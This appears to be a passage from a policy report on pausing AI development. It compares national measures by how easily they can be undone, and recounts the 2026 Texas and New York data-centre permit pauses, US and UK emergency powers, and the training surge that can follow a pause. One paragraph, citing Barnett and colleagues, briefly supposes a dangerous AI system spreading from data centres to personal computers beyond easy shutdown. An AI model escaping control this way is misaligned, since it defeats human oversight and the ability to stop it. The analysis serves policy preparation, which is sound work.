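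A government's blanket refusal to move first is least convincing when it has not prepared to move at all. A law that lets a minister stop a training run gives China no advantage until someone uses it. The same is true of a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, which Triolo considers necessary for the channel with Beijing anyway. The signatories of the July letter asked for this kind of preparation, but the accord reached two months later created no power to slow anything down.

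A government could also publicly promise to pause large training runs within a month of its rival doing so, provided that inspectors can confirm the rival's pause. If the rival refuses, the government loses nothing by having made the promise. If both governments make it, they still need to choose a starting date, which might be the only thing left to negotiate where the danger is shared. Where the temptation to cheat is strong, they would also have to agree on who the inspectors are and which buildings they can enter before either government could put much trust in the other's promise.

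## National measures compared by how easily they can be undone

Whether a government pauses alone or has promised to pause when its rival does, it needs a way to stop its own developers. Its options range from phoning the companies to having the chips removed from a data centre. Measures that take effect within hours are mostly easy to lift, but they tend to restrict only the use of finished models. Measures that restrict the computers themselves usually work more slowly and do more lasting damage.

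### The measures a state can take alone

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume the state already has the legal power it needs, except where the measure is itself a new law.

| Measure | What it reaches | Time to impose | Who can lift it | What may be lost | International rules a critic could raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to companies | Whatever they agree to stop, including training | Hours | The company | Little | Trade rules, if official pressure leaves no real choice |
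| Regulator's temporary order | Deployment at home, sometimes training data | Days | The regulator or a court | Users' access and work | Commitments on services; in the EU, rules on which authority may act |
| Export-control letter | Access by foreigners, and in practice perhaps by everyone | Hours | The department that sent it | Allies' access and trust | WTO limits on export restrictions, if a model counts as a good |
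| Emergency economic or communications powers | Dealings with foreign companies, networks, perhaps domestic computers | Days | The head of government, the legislature or a court | Contracts | Commitments on services; investment treaties |
| Stop on public purchasing | Deployment in public offices | Days | The purchasing authority | Tools that public staff rely on | WTO procurement agreement |
| Limits on grid connections or data centre permits | Future computers | Days to order, months or years to slow training | The government or regulator | Building time, deposits, investors' confidence | Investment treaties |
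| Statutory moratorium with an end date | Any activity the law names | Usually months | Nobody needs to; the legislature can also repeal it early | Months of progress | Commitments on services; investment treaties; EU harmonisation |
| Statutory moratorium without an end date | Any activity the law names | Usually months | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Progress, and companies that move abroad | The same, with a stronger claim for compensation |
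| Public takeover | Training, deployment and computers | Days, if a law allows it | The government or a court | Staff who resign | Investment treaty rules on expropriation |
| Removal of chips | Computers, and so both training and deployment | Weeks | The government, by reinstalling them | Months of use and much of the chips' value | Investment treaty rules on expropriation |

A request to pause is easy to undo because the company keeps the right to restart. But the request fails if the company refuses, as officials found with Anthropic in June 2026.

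Halting public purchases of AI can have a wide effect in a country where the state runs the hospitals and schools. The government doesn't have to show that a model is illegal, since any customer may stop buying, though a long contract may still entitle the supplier to payment. The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the members that have joined it, and it has its own security exception.

A takeover gives the state the most control in principle. Officials would hold the weights, the computers and the records, so they could stop a training run while leaving a hospital's chatbot on. But the company's engineers could resign, and the state might then be unable to repair the model or even run it. Returning the shares later would not bring those engineers back.

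Removing chips is rarely the best way to stop them, because cutting the building's power stops them within minutes and leaves everything in place. Removal makes sense mainly if the government expects someone to restore the power or must prove to a rival that the chips are idle. Chips stored for two years will also be well behind the newest ones when they are reinstalled.

### The Texas pause on grid approvals

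Texas has tried one of the slower measures. It is a US state, not a country, but it has its own electricity grid and attracts many data centres. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States will go there.

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, wrote to the state's utility commission and to ERCOT, which runs most of the grid, ordering them to audit the data centres waiting to connect before approving any more. ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90 percent came from data centres. Abbott (2026) complained that some companies had not complied with an earlier survey of their water and power use. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that only 28 of 377 had answered it. Abbott now demanded details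 of each project's tax breaks, power, water, owners and effects on its neighbours, and none of his reasons concerned dangerous AI models.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said the audit must be complete before "any data center project moves forward". KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains that the order covered much less in practice.

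| Data centre | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| 75 megawatts or more, joining ERCOT's grid (about 300 projects) | No approval until ERCOT had verified the project |
| 25 to 75 megawatts (more than 150 projects) | A survey, but the local utility could still connect it |
| Under 25 megawatts | None |
| Any size, with its own power plant and no grid connection | None |
| In El Paso or the parts of East Texas and the Panhandle outside ERCOT's grid | None |
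| Already connected | None |

The medium-sized group would be a serious gap in a pause on AI. KERA News mentions a 60-megawatt data centre in Houston. If a building that size held only AI processors, it could power about 40,000 H100s, the chip that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty uses as its yardstick, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Those chips could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

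Even large projects may have lost little time. ERCOT had already planned to check whether each one had land and permits while studying how much electricity the grid could supply. Abbott made it finish the check before the study. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that ERCOT paused the study and asked to miss the 7 August deadline for sorting the projects. It did not ask to move the 9 April 2027 date for the results. The law firm concludes that the directive was "not a moratorium on data center development". Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told KERA News it felt like "a pause in the start of the process". Beth Garza, who used to monitor the Texas electricity market, doubted that ERCOT would meet the April date even without the pause.

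Abbott widened the order on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). This partly closed the gap for sites with their own gas plants, which need air pollution permits. But in October two campaign groups noticed that the regulator was still approving some construction permits. The regulator then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. A government that orders a pause should check which approvals its systems issue automatically.

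### How the Texas pause ended, and may begin again

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. Later that month his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information about community impacts, though nobody had yet published the findings. The regulator resumed reviewing permits and soon issued at least one, an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

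The pause on grid approvals depended on the audit, which ERCOT was still completing on 3 December. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present the results a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95 percent of the projects had answered, a much higher share than in the earlier survey, but only six of more than 400 had said they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers. The pause has therefore given the state information that the public may see only as totals.

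Abbott's orders were easy to lift because no other body had to agree, and they are just as easy to reimpose. John Hall, who heads an environmental research centre in Houston, told Texas Public Radio that extending the moratorium was largely within the governor's authority (*Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and wants to keep approvals frozen until the legislature passes new protections. A bill signed by a majority of state senators would take effect on 1 September, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. If she waited until then, her pause would last more than seven months.

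Developers cannot recover everything they lose in such a pause. Under a draft rule, a large project that withdrew from the queue would get back only 20 percent of its remaining security deposit, though National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) predicted that regulators would reconsider. Developers that stayed did not know what they had to prove, because Abbott's letter listed the information to collect without giving the standard for approval. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that two similar projects could get opposite decisions without an explanation. Investors were nervous too, and shares in the data centre company CoreWeave fell by almost 19 percent in the days after the election, according to Zeitlin in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, although the whole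 election result may have contributed.

None of this stopped computers that were already running. A country could use a similar order to slow the training of models it expects in two or three years, but the order would not help against a model that is already dangerous. Such an order also rewards companies that build their own gas plants, which will remain after the pause.

### Emergency powers in existing law

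No US statute expressly lets a president stop AI training. The closest statute is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to secure supplies during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure.

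The allocation power is the one that could support a pause. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, forbid it to use certain facilities, or cap how much of a resource goes to a particular use. A president might therefore try to impose a 90-day cap on the number of processors that any company may use to train one model. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying an order is $10,000, a negligible sum for an AI company, but the Act also allows up to a year in prison.

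A court might still strike the order down. Congress meant the Act to get goods to where national defence needs them, and leaving processors idle does not do that. The government would have a stronger case if it reserved the computers for a purpose, such as repairing software that hospitals and power companies rely on. Before using the Act to control the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. The Supreme Court also expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic significance.

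Presidents have used the Act in milder ways. In April 2020 the government used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. In October 2023 President Biden used the part of the Act that concerns information to make developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, and a training pause under the Act would be just as simple to revoke. A pause might also be short-lived because most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years, so a government would first have to check that the power was still in force. Customers would bear part of the cost, because the Act protects companies from damages claims if they break a contract to obey it.

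The Act gives a president no general power to take over an AI company. It once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him after eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. The seizure lasted longer than the suspension of Claude Fable 5 or Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, so even an unlawful seizure can last longer than an emergency.

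Against foreign companies, a president would more likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once he has declared a national emergency, the Act lets him block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used it against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in 2020, but judges blocked both bans. They blocked the TikTok ban partly because the Act exempts informational materials, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt too. Older communications law also lets a president close certain networks in a war or another emergency, but using it would cut off far more than one model.

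Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has stricter time limits. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting energy supplies or health services, ministers can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. Ministers could in principle use them to order a data centre to shut down. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers may then make new ones. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing law must be inadequate. Ministers would therefore struggle to use this power against a training run that might produce a dangerous model next year. They did not use it even for COVID-19.

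In the United States, the SAFE AI Act and California's plan would create emergency powers specifically for stopping AI models, but both are still proposals. If enacted, they would remove much of the doubt about whether a court would accept an order to stop a model, which is the main weakness of using a law from 1950.

### How writers judge reversibility

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that the design of a halt must consider "reversibility once safety is assured". However, they grade individual measures by the readiness of the technology each one needs, not by reversibility. The grades range from "high", where no technical obstacle remains, to "low", where no working prototype exists. They grade data centre inspections and verifiable shutdowns of chip factories as high, and chips with built-in locks as low.

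A measure can be ready to use and still be hard to undo. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which a state might impose alone as a last resort. Existing chips would keep running, so hospitals and offices would notice little at first. But a factory takes time to restart, and nobody can make up for the lost production. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the moratorium alone might delay dangerous AI by decades, which seems optimistic. If developers keep needing a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, then in ten years the chips that exist today would be as useful for AI development as about 59,000 times as many are now. These efficiency gains might slow with fewer chips for experiments, but they would have to slow a great deal for the estimate to hold.

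The paper's appendix on emergencies gives a better reason to care about timing: a government that acts late may have only measures that can't be fully reversed. If a dangerous system runs only in data centres, the government can shut it down fairly easily and turn the machines on again later. If it has spread to personal computers, the options suggested for further research include cutting parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

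In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI but avoid heavy rules for now. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protections, pre-release tests, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. A legislature could repeal most of these without much loss. Winter and Bullock think AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and they warn that strict early regulation could push development into countries with less oversight. But they also expect that if a government waits until the risks are unmistakable to start building its capacity, it will be too late.

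They do not rank measures by reversibility either, but their argument supports passing a pause power before anyone intends to use it. The power would place little burden on developers until a minister signed an order. Even before then, a company deciding where to build a data centre would take the power into account, and investors could not rely on a definition that officials can change quickly.

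Some supporters of a slowdown would choose the measure to suit the source of the danger. If the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, the government could cap the computing power companies use for their own research and tax any use below the cap. A moratorium on data centres would take years to have the same effect and would also restrict harmless uses. If the fear is sudden mass unemployment, a tax on using the most capable systems would slow their spread, whereas a six-month training pause would leave companies free to replace staff with the models they already have.

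A tax or an adjustable cap is also easier to undo than a ban, because the government can loosen it a little and watch what happens. But officials would have to distinguish research computing from other computing, and companies would have reason to blur the distinction. Trade promises could also be an obstacle. For example, the US government might say that a tax on American chatbots broke Malaysia's promise not to impose digital services taxes.

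### Whether temporary pauses become permanent

Opponents of a pause often doubt that it would end. An official who lifts one takes the blame if a disaster follows, while hardly anyone blames an official for keeping a pause that prevents AI from helping to discover a medicine. A pause also creates supporters, such as workers whose jobs it protects.

Past cases give them some support. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The moratorium is still in force, partly because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament kept extending it, and it was still in force twenty years later. Many supporters would say these pauses lasted because the reasons for them still applied, so the cases don't prove that the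 pauses were mistakes.

Other pauses, such as the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have been short. That order had no end date, but Anthropic, its customers and several governments wanted the models back, and a single department could restore access. The whaling moratorium had a review clause, but a minority of governments could keep it in place by voting against any change. How long a pause lasts seems to depend more on who wants it lifted and how many parties must agree than on whether it set a date for ending or review.

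The data centre pauses of 2026 show the same pattern. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) lists exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education. The state legislature had passed its own moratorium bill, but according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), Hochul chose an order because it took effect immediately. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* reports that she will lift the halt once the state finishes its new standards. The Texas halt on environmental permits had no end date, and it ended in the second month after Abbott ordered it.

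New York could be patient because it had only six data centres in planning in February, according to a count in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). An expiry date is less firm if the official who imposed the measure can also extend it. The British emergency rules are stricter because ministers need Parliament's approval within days. The GDPR's three-month limit is also stricter because an Italian regulator cannot extend it alone.

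### The rush before and after a pause

A pause can also end too abruptly. If a government stops large training runs for a year but lets research and chip production continue, developers will have better methods and more chips when the pause ends, and may move straight to a much larger run.

Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the supply of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a developer whose share of the chips stayed the same could make its first training run after a one-year pause effectively 9.5 times as large as its last run before the pause.

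| What continues during a one-year training pause | Effective size of the first run afterwards |
|---|---|
| Research and chip supply | 9.5 times the last run |
| Chip supply only | 3.2 times |
| Research only | 3 times |
| Neither | The same |

Without a pause, developers would have reached the same size through several smaller steps, and testers could have looked for problems at each one. In the first row, the pause removes the intermediate models but barely delays the largest one. The real jump would probably be smaller, because developers learn from each run and use the income from new models to buy chips. Researchers would also have had a year to study existing models and improve their safeguards. But a government that pauses training only to gain time should not assume that a year's pause delays everything by a year.

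The government could soften the jump by raising a cap in steps. If it did so by equal percentages each month for six months, until developers had caught up with where they would have been, each step would raise the cap to about 1.8 times its previous level. Growth in an ordinary month is about 1.2 times, so this is still fast, but it gives testers six chances to stop.

An end date alone does not prevent a surge in training when a pause ends, and may make it worse, because companies can plan their largest run for the day after. A review clause sets no date, but it also leaves hospitals, investors and allies uncertain about when the pause will end. A government could instead let each order lapse after, say, 60 days unless the legislature renewed it, publish the test a developer must pass, and lift the pause in steps. Companies could then predict the worst case without knowing exactly when they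 could train at full scale. This plan would not stop foreign developers from training during the pause.

Developers may also rush before a pause begins. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop Texas projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat. Zeitlin cites an estimate of 25 gigawatts under construction in the state and 4.6 gigawatts with permits. About 90 gigawatts more have been announced or have submitted grid studies at most. The owners of those early-stage projects had more than two months between the election and her inauguration to seek approval. A government that announces an AI training pause in advance would give developers a similar reason to start their largest runs early. It could avoid this by applying the pause to runs started on or after the announcement date, or by issuing the order the same day it is announced, as the US government did with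 Anthropic.
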